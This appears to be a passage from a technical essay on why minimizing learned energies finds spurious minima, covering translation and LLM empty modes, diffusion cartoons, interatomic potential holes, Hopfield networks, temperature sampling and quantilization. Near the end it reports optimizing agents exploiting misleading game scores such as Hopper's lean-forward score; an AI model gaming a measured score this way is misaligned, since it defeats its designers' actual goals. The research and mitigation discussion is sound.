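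For continuous candidates, the minimum also depends on the scale used to measure them. If the logarithm of a particle's size is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density of the logarithm peaks at a size of 1, but the density of the size peaks at 0.37. The choice of scale doesn't affect samples, because both densities describe the same particles.

### Exact search in translation

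A translation model gives a probability to each next word, and the energy of a translation is minus the logarithm of the product of its words' probabilities. The usual search method, *beam search*, extends a few partial translations at a time and can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that always finds it. Every additional word raises the energy, so the search can abandon a partial translation as soon as its energy exceeds that of the best complete translation found so far.

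They translated 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word each time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The model's most probable translation was the empty string for more than half the sentences. For three other networks, the share was between 25.8% and 47.7%. The empty string was nearly always the most probable output for sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words).

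The minimum was good when exact search considered only translations of the same length as the human one. On the 48% of the test set used for this comparison, this search scored 37.9, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Ruling out only translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence still left many that were too short.

### Why the empty string wins

Stahlberg and Byrne called this a serious model error, but later researchers have disagreed. The question is difficult because even the best translation becomes less probable as it gets longer. If the best choice for each word has a probability of ½, the best 10-word translation has a probability of about one in a thousand, the best 20-word translation about one in a million, and the best 40-word translation about one in a trillion. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is less probable than the best 10-word translation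 but more probable than the other two.

Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 100,000. If 1 in 100,000 training examples really has an empty translation, that probability is correct. If none does, it is a model error, but it adds only 0.00001 to the average training loss per sentence, so training does little to correct it.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained model can have this problem. Suppose a text has 20 equally good versions, and a fraction ε of the training examples is replaced with one of 10 bad outputs. A bad output becomes the mode only when ε exceeds 1/3. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, the threshold falls to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would far exceed that threshold, although a sampler would return a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

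Their measurements fit this explanation. In a Chinese-English translation model, the probability of the empty string fell as the source sentence got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any single good translation. They also ran exact searches on language models:

| Model | Prompts whose most probable output is empty |
|---|---|
| Chinese-English translation model | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 trained on short stories | 28.7% |
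| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions) | 16% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA-7B trained for chat) | 7.7% |

Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact, so the probability was split among only a few good answers. The difference between LLaMA-7B and the two models trained on complete answers suggests that the training data matter a lot. All these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

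Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, defend translation models on different grounds. They found that the models' distributions reproduce various statistics of the data well, and that the most probable translations have so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary". Yoshida (2024), in the thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, agrees with judging a model by its whole distribution, but still looks for a cause of the bad modes. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, finds the existing explanations incomplete and points to the difficulty of generalizing to unseen contexts.

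These explanations are compatible. When probability is spread over a very large number of good translations, a tiny amount of bad data or a tiny model error can determine the mode. Agreement on general statistics can't rule out an error of 1 in 100,000, but counting the empty translations in the training data would help show whether bad data or model error is responsible.

Low energy is still a poor sign of quality in newer work. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity, meaning low average energy per token, in text that had degenerated into loops.

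### Cartoons and blurry photographs

Many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at each step. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) ran such a sampler normally down to a chosen noise level, then left out the fresh noise for the remaining steps. If the data are Gaussian, this gives nearly the most probable completion of the noisy image. For real images the result is only approximate, so images with lower energy may exist.

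On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they compared the result with 512 ordinary completions at several noise levels, and none was more probable than the result. The table gives average energies in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. These energies can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
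|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the high-density faces have about 2⁹⁸⁷⁰⁰⁰ times the density of the ordinary ones, but they are bad photographs. Leaving out the noise produced blank images when done early, cartoons when done somewhat later, and blurry pictures when done near the end, although the training collections contained no cartoons.

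When Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces, the model's estimate of their probability always rose. Across 1,344 images, the estimate had a 97% correlation with how small a file the image compresses to. But the images spanned seven levels of blur, from none to very strong, and much of the correlation may come from the blur, so it is weaker evidence about differences between sharp photographs.

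### Learned normalized densities

Standard diffusion models learn the slope of the energy, so recovering the energy itself takes many network evaluations. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) train a network that outputs the energy directly, given an image and a noise level. Training matches the energy's slope with respect to both the image and the noise level. The noise-level slope determines the relative depths of separate clusters, because the clusters merge at high noise. At the highest noise level the distribution is nearly Gaussian, which fixes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

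They tested this on a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions with standard deviations 1 and 4, whose samples lie near two spheres with radii of about 31.6 and 126. The new method recovered the known energy, but ordinary score matching did not. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) later extended the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

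The researchers then measured the energies of 50,000 greyscale test photographs with 4,096 pixels each. The densities differed by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, whereas the factor would be less than 10²⁰⁰ for 50,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in the same number of dimensions. Photographs of small objects on plain backgrounds had the highest densities, and dense textures had the lowest. A uniform grey image had a higher density than any of the example photographs marked on their plot.

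So the Gaussian example is an imperfect guide to photographs. In the Gaussian, an energy far below 500 identifies an atypical candidate, but the energies of real photographs vary so widely that a low energy alone is weak evidence that a candidate is atypical.

But minimization removes detail in both cases. Reducing a photograph's contrast raises its probability, much as moving towards the origin does in the Gaussian. Guth and colleagues also ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on the log-probability from each of ten images. The resulting images were generally smoother, and the density rose by a factor of up to about 10³³⁵⁹. The five most probable starting images did not become more probable, but this may be due to numerical instability, so it doesn't show that they were energy minima.

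### Model error or a true property of the density

Guth and colleagues explain how a rare kind of image can correctly have a very low energy. If a class of images has frequency f and a typical width r in each of d dimensions, its energy is approximately

d · ln r − ln f.

Suppose one photograph in a trillion is badly out of focus, and such photographs vary half as much in every direction as sharp ones. In 4,096 dimensions, this narrower spread lowers their energy by 2,839, while their rarity raises it by only 28. An exact density would therefore be far higher for blurry photographs than for sharp ones. The same effect produces the bad outputs in Yoshida and colleagues' example.

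There is good evidence that learned image energies are accurate for photographs. Two networks that Guth and colleagues trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave almost the same energies, typically differing by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, compared with an increase of 8.2 in the most successful gradient ascent. But the networks could share a bias, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing in the training controls the energy away from the data. Cartoons from a model trained only on photographs could therefore result from errors in the model, and manifold overfitting could make the depth of the energy arbitrary even among plausible images.

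Data alone may not settle the question. Setting the Gaussian's energy to 312.5 everywhere within a distance of 25 from the origin would change the distribution by less than 10⁻²⁰, a difference too small to detect with any realistic data set. The claim that the energy at the origin is 0 therefore rests on the assumed shape of the distribution, not on observations near the origin. The empty translation is easier to investigate because it is a single outcome whose occurrences can be counted.

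### Choosing a remedy

More data can correct the energy where the model is wrong, but it can't remove a minimum that comes from the true density. Pessimistic training may do harm. In the Gaussian, every descent from a sample heads towards the origin, so penalizing the end points would flatten the energy's slope at the data, where it is correct.

A practical first test is to draw samples from the model at T = 1. Bad samples indicate a model error or a sampler that hasn't run properly. If the samples are good but the minimum is bad, the energy at the minimum could still be wrong. Either way, the user can avoid the bad minimum by sampling instead of minimizing.

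Someone who needs a single answer can change the objective. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. The translation and story models' outputs were nearly always fluent when the length was sufficient. Fixing the length removed only one kind of bad mode. LLaMA-7B also tended to repeat the prompt, so for that model they used a classifier to guide an approximate search.

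Eikema and Aziz recommend *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which usually samples many translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty translation can be returned only if it resembles most of the samples. Eikema and Aziz found that an approximation of this method gave competitive results.

### Why design objectives are different

A density measures how common candidates are, whereas a reference objective for design measures how good they are. If ½‖x‖² were the true running cost of a machine with 1,000 settings, the origin would be the best design, no matter how much it differed from existing machines. A design's cost also doesn't depend on the units used to describe the design. A surrogate that matched the true cost everywhere would therefore have no bad minimum of this kind, and neither does a planner's true distance to the goal.

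The same problem occurs when a design search adds a density's energy to its objective to stay near the data. Suppose the data follow the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian and the predicted value of a design is 3x₁. Minimizing ½‖x‖² − 3x₁ gives x₁ = 3 and sets the other 999 numbers to zero, which no design in the data resembles. Limiting the energy doesn't prevent this either. With a limit of 545, two standard deviations above its average over the data, maximizing 3x₁ gives x₁ = 33 and zeros everywhere else. Sampling from the density proportional to exp(−½‖x‖² + 3x₁) shifts the average of x₁ to 3 and leaves the other 999 numbers as varied as in the data.

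## Whether sampling at a higher temperature avoids spurious minima

A minimizer can end in the lowest-energy region, however small it is, but a sampler rarely visits a very small region. Sampling can therefore avoid a spurious minimum that is deep but narrow. Whether it does depends on the temperature, and in some problems no temperature works.

### Volume against depth

At temperature T, the Boltzmann distribution gives a region R the probability

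P(R) = (1/Z) ∫_R exp(−E(x)/T) dx.

If the energy is roughly constant at E_R throughout the region, the integral is simply the region's volume V_R times exp(−E_R/T), so

P(R) ∝ V_R · exp(−E_R/T) = exp(ln V_R − E_R/T).

The exponent ln V_R − E_R/T is the region's log-weight. A region whose log-weight is 5 higher than another's is e⁵ (about 150) times as likely.

Suppose a design space has three regions. Only differences matter, so the valid designs can have energy 0 and log-volume 0.

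| Region | Energy | Log-volume | Log-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid designs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious pit | −10 | −20 | −20 + 10/T |
| Everything else (junk) | 60 | 50 | 50 − 60/T |

The pit outweighs the valid designs when 10/T is more than 20, which means below T = 0.5. Junk outweighs them when 60/T is less than 50, which means above T = 1.2. Between these temperatures, most samples are valid:

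| T | Pit | Valid designs | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.06% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.002% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 1.3 | 0% | 2.1% | 97.9% |

If the pit's energy is −30 instead of −10, its log-weight becomes −20 + 30/T, and it outweighs the valid designs up to T = 1.5. Junk still outweighs them above T = 1.2, so valid designs are not the most common samples at any temperature. Even at the best temperature, about 1.27, fewer than 2% of the samples are valid.

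### When a suitable temperature exists

In general, let the pit be deeper than the valid region by D and smaller by a factor of eᵛ, and let junk be higher by H and larger by a factor of eʷ. The valid region outweighs both when

D/v < T < H/w,

so a suitable temperature exists only if D/v is less than H/w. In the example H/w is 1.2, and the range disappears once the pit is 24 deep.

This assumes that the pit is smaller than the valid region. If it is larger, it has more probability than the valid designs at every temperature. In the regression example with a = 0.5 and b = 0, which is an extreme case, the predicted energy falls without limit as x₂ decreases, so the integral for Z is infinite at every temperature and there is no Boltzmann distribution to sample from.

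Many small pits can be as harmful as one large pit, because N pits of the same size and depth add ln N to the log-volume. The lower threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.76 with 1,000 copies of the original pit, and to 1.2 with about 120,000 copies, at which point the range disappears.

The rule for flat regions also holds for real minima, which are bowl-shaped. If two bowls have the same shape in d dimensions and one is narrower by a factor of k in every direction, its log-volume is lower by d·ln k at any temperature, because samples in both bowls spread out in proportion to √T. The earlier hole in image space was half as wide as the data region in each of 3,072 directions, and its energy was lower by 100. Its threshold temperature is 100/(3,072 · ln 2), or 0.047. This is far below T = 1, but a sampler at T = 0.04 would spend nearly all its time in the hole. The same volume factor keeps samples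 at T = 1 away from atypical minima, such as the centre of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian.

The main practical difficulty is choosing the temperature. An engineer can't calculate a safe value in advance because it depends on the depth and volume of spurious minima that haven't been found yet. The engineer has to sample at several temperatures and evaluate the samples with the reference objective.

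### Holes in learned interatomic potentials

The clearest comparison of minimization and sampling on the same learned energy comes from Hellyar, Salzbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead*. They explored a neural network potential for lead with *nested sampling*, which measures volume directly:

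1. Spread K random arrangements of atoms, called walkers, evenly over the space.
2. Remove the walker with the highest enthalpy (energy plus a term for pressure) and record it.
3. Replace it with a new random arrangement of lower enthalpy. In practice, copy one of the remaining walkers and move it at random.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Each iteration multiplies the remaining volume by about K/(K + 1). The records therefore give the volume below each enthalpy, which is enough to calculate averages at any temperature. With K = 480 walkers and 325,000 iterations, the remaining volume falls to about e⁻⁶⁷⁶ of the original.

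To identify crystal structures, the researchers then minimized arrangements taken from the nested sampling. Many of the minimized structures had a few atoms only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, which is physically impossible. These structures did not appear in the sampling itself. Hellyar and colleagues infer that the spurious minima must have very little volume and don't affect the material's predicted behaviour at realistic temperatures. A different minimizer produced fewer of these structures, so their number depends on the search procedure as well as the potential.

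This is good evidence that a minimizer can find holes that a sampler misses, but it does not test the difficult case, where a hole has lower energy than the best real structure. The holes here were only local minima with higher energy than that structure. A region that is both higher in energy and smaller than the valid one can't account for most of the samples at any temperature.

The sampling might also have missed the holes for two other reasons. For this potential, all the initial walkers had atoms at least 3.0 Å apart, so none started in a hole. Nested sampling can also lose a small region, because 480 walkers can't reliably represent one that has much less than 1/480 of the remaining volume. This happened in the same study with a different potential, when the run at one pressure lost every walker in the structure with the lowest enthalpy and ended in the wrong structure.

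Hellyar and colleagues conclude that the sampling showed no apparent fault in the energy surface. Such a result can reassure someone who plans to sample the surface, but not someone who plans to minimize over it.

Spurious minima can be much deeper. In *Regularised Atomic Body-Ordered Permutation-Invariant Polynomials for the Construction of Interatomic Potentials* (2019), van der Oord, Csányi and colleagues fitted potentials that add separate terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of atoms, with and without measures to keep the fit smooth. They then searched each term for its lowest energy.

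| Material | Atoms in the group | Lowest energy, ordinary fit | Lowest energy, smoothed fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 2 | −273 | −0.08 |
| Tungsten | 3 | −192,359 | −0.06 |
| Tungsten | 4 | −4,877 | −0.18 |
| Silicon | 2 | −0.66 | −0.08 |
| Silicon | 3 | −2,934 | −0.6 |
| Silicon | 4 | −447 | −0.11 |

The researchers warn that the Boltzmann distribution amplifies holes exponentially at low and moderate temperatures, so a simulation can fail catastrophically. At room temperature, where T is about 0.026 electronvolts, a hole 273 electronvolts deep has its probability multiplied by about e¹⁰⁵⁰⁰. At 3,000 K the factor is still more than e¹⁰⁰⁰. The hole's small volume can't compensate. Two atoms have only one distance between them, and a hole that covers a thousandth of the possible distances lowers the exponent by only about 7.

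These are energies of separate terms, and other terms could partly cancel them in a complete structure. But the holes did cause trouble in practice: when the researchers used the ordinary silicon fit to relax a crystal with a missing atom, the search found no minimum. Average errors did not reveal the problem, since the two fits had nearly the same energy errors (0.47 and 0.45 meV) on tungsten structures from ordinary simulations.

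The remedy in this case was to change the energy function rather than the temperature. The smoothed fits penalize strong curvature, switch off the terms for three or more atoms at very short distances, and replace the pair term at those distances with a function that always pushes atoms apart.

It isn't clear which of these two studies' results are more typical of current potentials. Cărare and colleagues found unphysical minima in every learned potential they tested, and they suggest that such minima may have significant statistical weight and interfere with sampling. Whether they do depends on the volume and depth of the minima, which a count of minima doesn't measure.

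### Mixture states in Hopfield networks

Physicists worked out exactly how temperature affects spurious minima in one kind of network forty years ago. A Hopfield network stores p patterns, each a list of N values of +1 or −1. Its energy per unit is, up to a constant,

−½ (m₁² + m₂² + … + m_p²),

where m₁ is the overlap between the network's state and the first pattern. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated state. A stored pattern therefore has an energy of about −0.5 per unit.

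The energy also has minima that are not stored patterns. If each unit takes the majority value of three random patterns, the state has an overlap of ½ with each of them and an energy of −0.375. These *mixture states* can trap a search that should have recalled one pattern.

In *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky analyzed very large networks with a fixed number of stored patterns. The stored patterns become stable below T = 1, but mixtures of them become stable only below T = 0.46. A sampler at a temperature between 0.46 and 1 can therefore recall stored patterns without getting trapped in mixtures.

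The threshold can be checked with a short calculation. At temperature T, a mixture of three patterns has an overlap m with each, where

m = ¼ [tanh(3m/T) + tanh(m/T)].

The mixture is stable against sliding towards one of its patterns only if

T > 1 − tanh²(m/T).

At low temperatures the right-hand side is close to zero and the condition holds. As T rises, the units on which the three patterns disagree fluctuate more, and the right-hand side grows faster than T. The two sides become equal at T = 0.46.

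Higher temperatures also blur the memories. The overlap with a recalled pattern satisfies m = tanh(m/T), which gives the following error rates:

| T | Units that differ from the pattern at a given moment |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 14.5% |
| 0.95 | 31% |

The best temperature is therefore just above 0.46.

Mixture states have higher energy than stored patterns, so a more thorough minimization would avoid them too. They resemble candidate A in the earlier example, where the search gets trapped, and not candidate C, where the lowest energy is wrong. This result is often a reason for optimism about temperature, but it covers only the first kind of failure.

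The second paper by the same researchers, *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985), includes a case closer to candidate C. When the number of patterns grows in proportion to the size of the network (p = αN), a new kind of state appears that has no substantial overlap with any stored pattern. The researchers call it "truly 'spurious'". It exists at every temperature below 1 + √α, but memories exist only below 1, so no temperature removes this state while keeping the memories.

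Which of the two is favoured depends on α:

| Patterns per unit (α) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.051 | Memories are favoured at low temperatures, the spurious state at higher ones |
| 0.051 to 0.138 | The spurious state is favoured at every temperature, but memories are stable |
| Above 0.138 | Memories are no longer stable |

These thresholds come from an approximation, and Amit and colleagues expect an exact calculation to raise the first one and perhaps the second slightly.

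In the first row, raising the temperature makes the result worse because the spurious state covers more configurations than a memory but has higher energy, like junk in the three-region example. In the second row, accurate sampling would return the spurious state almost every time. The network still recalls patterns only because the search starts near one and the barriers around it grow with the size of the network, so in practice the search never leaves. A sampler that crossed those barriers would recall patterns less reliably.

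These numbers show that raising the temperature can be right for one kind of spurious state and wrong for another in the same Hopfield network. The numbers don't apply to other networks, because a Hopfield network's energy comes from a formula rather than from gradient training.

### Adding a base distribution

Sampling at too high a temperature produces junk because the Boltzmann distribution weights every part of the space equally before accounting for energy. Reweighting a base distribution p₀ by exp(−E(x)/T) removes this upper limit, because high-temperature samples are then ordinary draws from p₀. The rule stays the same except that the logarithm of a region's base probability replaces its log-volume.

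Dai and Du use "residual energy model" for a base distribution p₀ reweighted by an energy, and show that any energy model can be written this way with the new energy Ẽ(x) = E(x) + ln p₀(x). The two forms are equivalent only at T = 1. A high temperature applied to the original energy E flattens the whole distribution, including the part that distinguishes plausible candidates from junk, while one applied only to Ẽ brings the distribution close to p₀. Anyone who raises the temperature of a model with a base distribution should check whether it applies to E or only to Ẽ.

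In the three-region example, suppose p₀ assigns nearly all its probability to valid designs, practically none to junk, and e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion) to the pit. With the pit's energy at −30, sampling at any temperature well above 1.5 now returns mostly valid designs.

But a high temperature also weakens the preference for low-energy designs, even where the energy is accurate. Suppose the energies of valid designs from p₀ are accurate and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reweighting by exp(−E/T) shifts their mean to −1/T.

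| T | Average energy of the valid samples | Share of samples in the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | 44% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | −0.33 | 0.004% |

At T = 2, samples rarely fall in the pit, but the improvement is slightly smaller than from drawing two candidates from p₀ and keeping the better one. The decoupled conservative objective model is a sampler of this kind, and its weight on reward involves the same compromise between avoiding spurious minima and finding better candidates.

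### A limit that does not depend on depth

A sampler can protect against pits of any depth if it limits how much more likely than the base distribution it makes any candidate. Suppose that its density p satisfies

p(x) ≤ C · p₀(x) for every x.

Integrating both sides over a region R gives

P(R) ≤ C · P₀(R).

A region with a small base probability therefore keeps a small probability, whatever energy the network assigns to it.

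Quantilization, illustrated earlier with a heap of apples, satisfies this bound. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper announced in *New paper* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks candidates by learned energy, keeps the lowest-energy fraction q under the base distribution p₀, and draws one of those at random in proportion to p₀. Its density is p₀(x)/q within the kept fraction and zero elsewhere, so C = 1/q. If a pit has base probability 0.000001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer returns a candidate from the pit with probability at most 0.0001.

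One can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 candidates from p₀, keeping the 100 with the lowest energy and returning one of them at random. About 1% of the time, the 10,000 include a candidate from the pit. If they do, it will be among the 100, and the final draw picks it 1% of the time, so the probability of returning a candidate from the pit is again 0.0001.

*When to use quantilization* explains that, for a given C, no sampler achieves a better average score than the quantilizer. To lower the average energy as far as possible, a sampler should give each candidate as much probability as the limit allows, starting with the lowest-energy ones, until it has no probability left to assign. A quantilizer does this.

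The best 1% of a normal distribution has an average energy 2.67 standard deviations below the mean. In the previous example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore improves the energy by 2.67 standard deviations while sampling from the pit with probability at most 0.0000002. A Boltzmann sampler needs T = 0.375 for the same improvement among valid designs, and at that temperature almost all its samples come from the pit.

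An engineer who prefers to use temperature can get a similar bound by putting a floor under the energy. If the average energy under p₀ is Ē and the sampler treats every energy below −B as −B, then

C ≤ exp((Ē + B)/T).

This follows because the average of exp(−E/T) is at least exp(−Ē/T). With Ē = 0, B = 4 and T = 1, C is at most 55. The floor hardly affects ordinary designs, since few have energies below −4, but a pit deeper than that is no longer more likely to be sampled than one at −4.

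Adding a penalty for low density to a minimizer doesn't limit how much more likely it can make a point than the base distribution does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a single point in a continuous space has zero probability under the base distribution. A method that always returns the one best point therefore makes that point infinitely more likely, however heavily it weights resemblance to the data.

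### What the bound says about value

The probability bound also limits the average harm from model error. Let e(x) be the amount by which the learned energy understates the true cost, counting overstatements as zero. If e averages k under the base distribution, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer, so

average true cost ≤ average learned energy + k/q.

With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the true cost is on average at most 0.1 worse than predicted.

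Carey states this guarantee in terms of a hidden reward, the part of the designer's goal that the measured score leaves out. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden reward. Without one, a huge hidden benefit on some candidates could offset a huge hidden harm on others, so that the average under the base distribution looks harmless. A quantilizer might then select only the harmful candidates. Counting overstatements as zero prevents this offsetting, but k then has to include every serious understatement, even one that occurs in a millionth of candidates. This makes k hard to estimate from a modest number of reference evaluations.

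Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. Each agent received a misleading score. In Hopper, for example, the score measured how far a simulated robot leaned forward, but the true goal was to keep going and move forward. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the best-scoring recordings.

| Game | Recordings | Quantilizers against ordinary optimization | Quantilizers against imitating all recordings |
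|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Better | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Better | Somewhat worse |

The optimizers exploited the misleading score in all three games, so the first comparison supports the theory. The second comparison is less encouraging, because imitation doesn't use the score. Video Pinball was also the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

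Small samples may explain part of this. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer for Video Pinball has only about four recordings to imitate. A network that imitates recordings can also produce actions that no human took, and then the density bound no longer holds. The scores in these games were simple formulas, not learned energies. Carey notes that other researchers independently came up with quantilization in 2017 to plan with a learned world model, but that they did not analyze in much detail why it worked.

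### When the base distribution contains the fault

The bound is useful only if the probability of a faulty candidate under the base distribution is much smaller than q. If 2% of the base candidates are faulty and the network gives them all low energy, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can return a faulty candidate every time.

A base distribution can easily fail to correct errors in the learned energy if both come from the same flawed data. In the Wall task, the recordings understate how far each action moves the agent, so a base distribution learned from them could not correct the world model. A learned base distribution can also have its own spurious minima.

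The bound also limits how often a quantilizer draws good candidates. If a much better kind of design has a base probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws it with probability at most one in ten million. Quantilizers therefore suit problems where the best of the ordinary candidates are good enough, but not searches for something unlike the data.

Repeated use also weakens the protection. A planner that runs 1,000 times, with a probability of 0.0001 of choosing a bad plan each time, has about a 10% chance of choosing at least one. Quantilizing each action separately also weakens it, because the increases in probability multiply across actions. With q = 0.1 and five actions, a bad sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, whereas quantilizing whole sequences with the same q limits the increase to a factor of 10.

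### Heavy-tailed errors and softer limits

Boltzmann reweighting limits the departure from the base distribution in a softer way. For a given T, it is the distribution that minimizes

average energy + T · KL(p‖p₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) over samples from p. This limits the average logarithm of the density ratio but not its largest value.

The difference is large for rare pits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the base distribution, and it samples a pit with a base probability of 0.000001 with probability at most 0.0001. Another sampler with the same KL divergence could sample that pit with probability 0.38. KL divergence is an average of the log probability ratio over all samples, and the samples outside the pit would keep that average down because they would look like ordinary draws from the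 base distribution.

Whether a Boltzmann sampler avoids spurious minima depends on how deep the rare pits are. At temperature T, a pit with base probability ε and depth D dominates roughly when D exceeds T · ln(1/ε). If errors have a heavy tail, for example, the probability of a pit deeper than D might be 1/D².

| Base probability of the pit | Depth | T needed to suppress it | Quantilizer's limit, q = 0.01 |
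|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | Above 11 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | Above 72 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00000001 | 10,000 | Above 543 | 0.000001 |

Avoiding rarer pits takes a higher temperature, so no single temperature is enough for all of them. If the errors have an exponential tail, where the probability of a pit deeper than D is exp(−D/s), any temperature above s keeps the total weight of the pits finite. If the errors are normally distributed, even a low temperature does so, although a particular pit can still account for most of the weight.

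Kwa and colleagues examined only one reward model closely and found no sign of heavy tails, so this objection may not apply to every learned energy. Still, putting a lower bound on the energy is an easy precaution.

### Chains that do not reach the stated distribution

All these calculations assume that the sampler draws from its target distribution. A Langevin chain does so only after it has had time to cross the barriers between regions, and the crossing time grows roughly as exp(barrier height/T). With a barrier of 20 and T = 1, this factor is nearly 500 million, so a chain of 50,000 steps will almost certainly stay in the region where it started or the first one it fell into.

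The share of short chains that end in a pit therefore depends on where they start and which way the energy slopes, rather than on the pit's volume and depth. Chains that start at good designs may stay near them even if longer chains would spend most of their time in the pit, much as a crowded Hopfield network can stay near a stored memory when it starts there. But chains that start from random noise may end in a pit that accurate sampling would almost never visit. The minimizations in the lead study are the limiting case of such chains, in which the steps have no noise.

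Noise that is too small for the step size lowers the effective temperature. With a step size of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effective temperature is 0.00125. That is far below the threshold of 0.5 in the three-region example, so even a very long chain would end up in the pit.

Methods that cross barriers more easily can help. Hellyar and colleagues also used a version of nested sampling that runs simulations at several pressures and exchanges walkers between them, which made the results smoother and took about a fifth of the computation for the simpler potentials. But better sampling only brings the results closer to the stated distribution, so if a spurious minimum dominates that distribution, a better sampler finds it sooner.

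### Selecting among the samples

People often draw many samples and keep the one with the lowest energy, but this turns sampling back into minimization. Suppose a well-chosen temperature or a quantilizer has reduced the chance that a sample falls in the pit to 0.0001, and the pit has lower energy than any valid design. The user will then keep a sample from the pit whenever at least one falls there.

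| Samples drawn | Probability that the lowest-energy sample is from the pit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

Keeping the best of n samples multiplies the density bound C by up to n. If the samples come directly from the base distribution, C is n, so the best of 100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Its average improvement is slightly smaller, 2.51 standard deviations instead of 2.67 for normally distributed energies. Keeping the best of a few samples is therefore mild optimization, unless it is combined with a low temperature or a small q.

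Repeated reweighting has a similar effect. If a sampler reweights its own output by exp(−E/T) in each of 30 rounds, the factors multiply to exp(−30E/T), so the final temperature is T/30. This may be part of why MPPI, which weights its samples by temperature in every round, did worse than the cross-entropy method on Wall.

Selecting samples by the reference objective avoids this problem, because a candidate from a spurious minimum then scores worse than any valid one. If the budget allows 20 evaluations of the reference objective, measuring 20 samples and keeping the best is better than using all 20 evaluations on the sample with the lowest learned energy.
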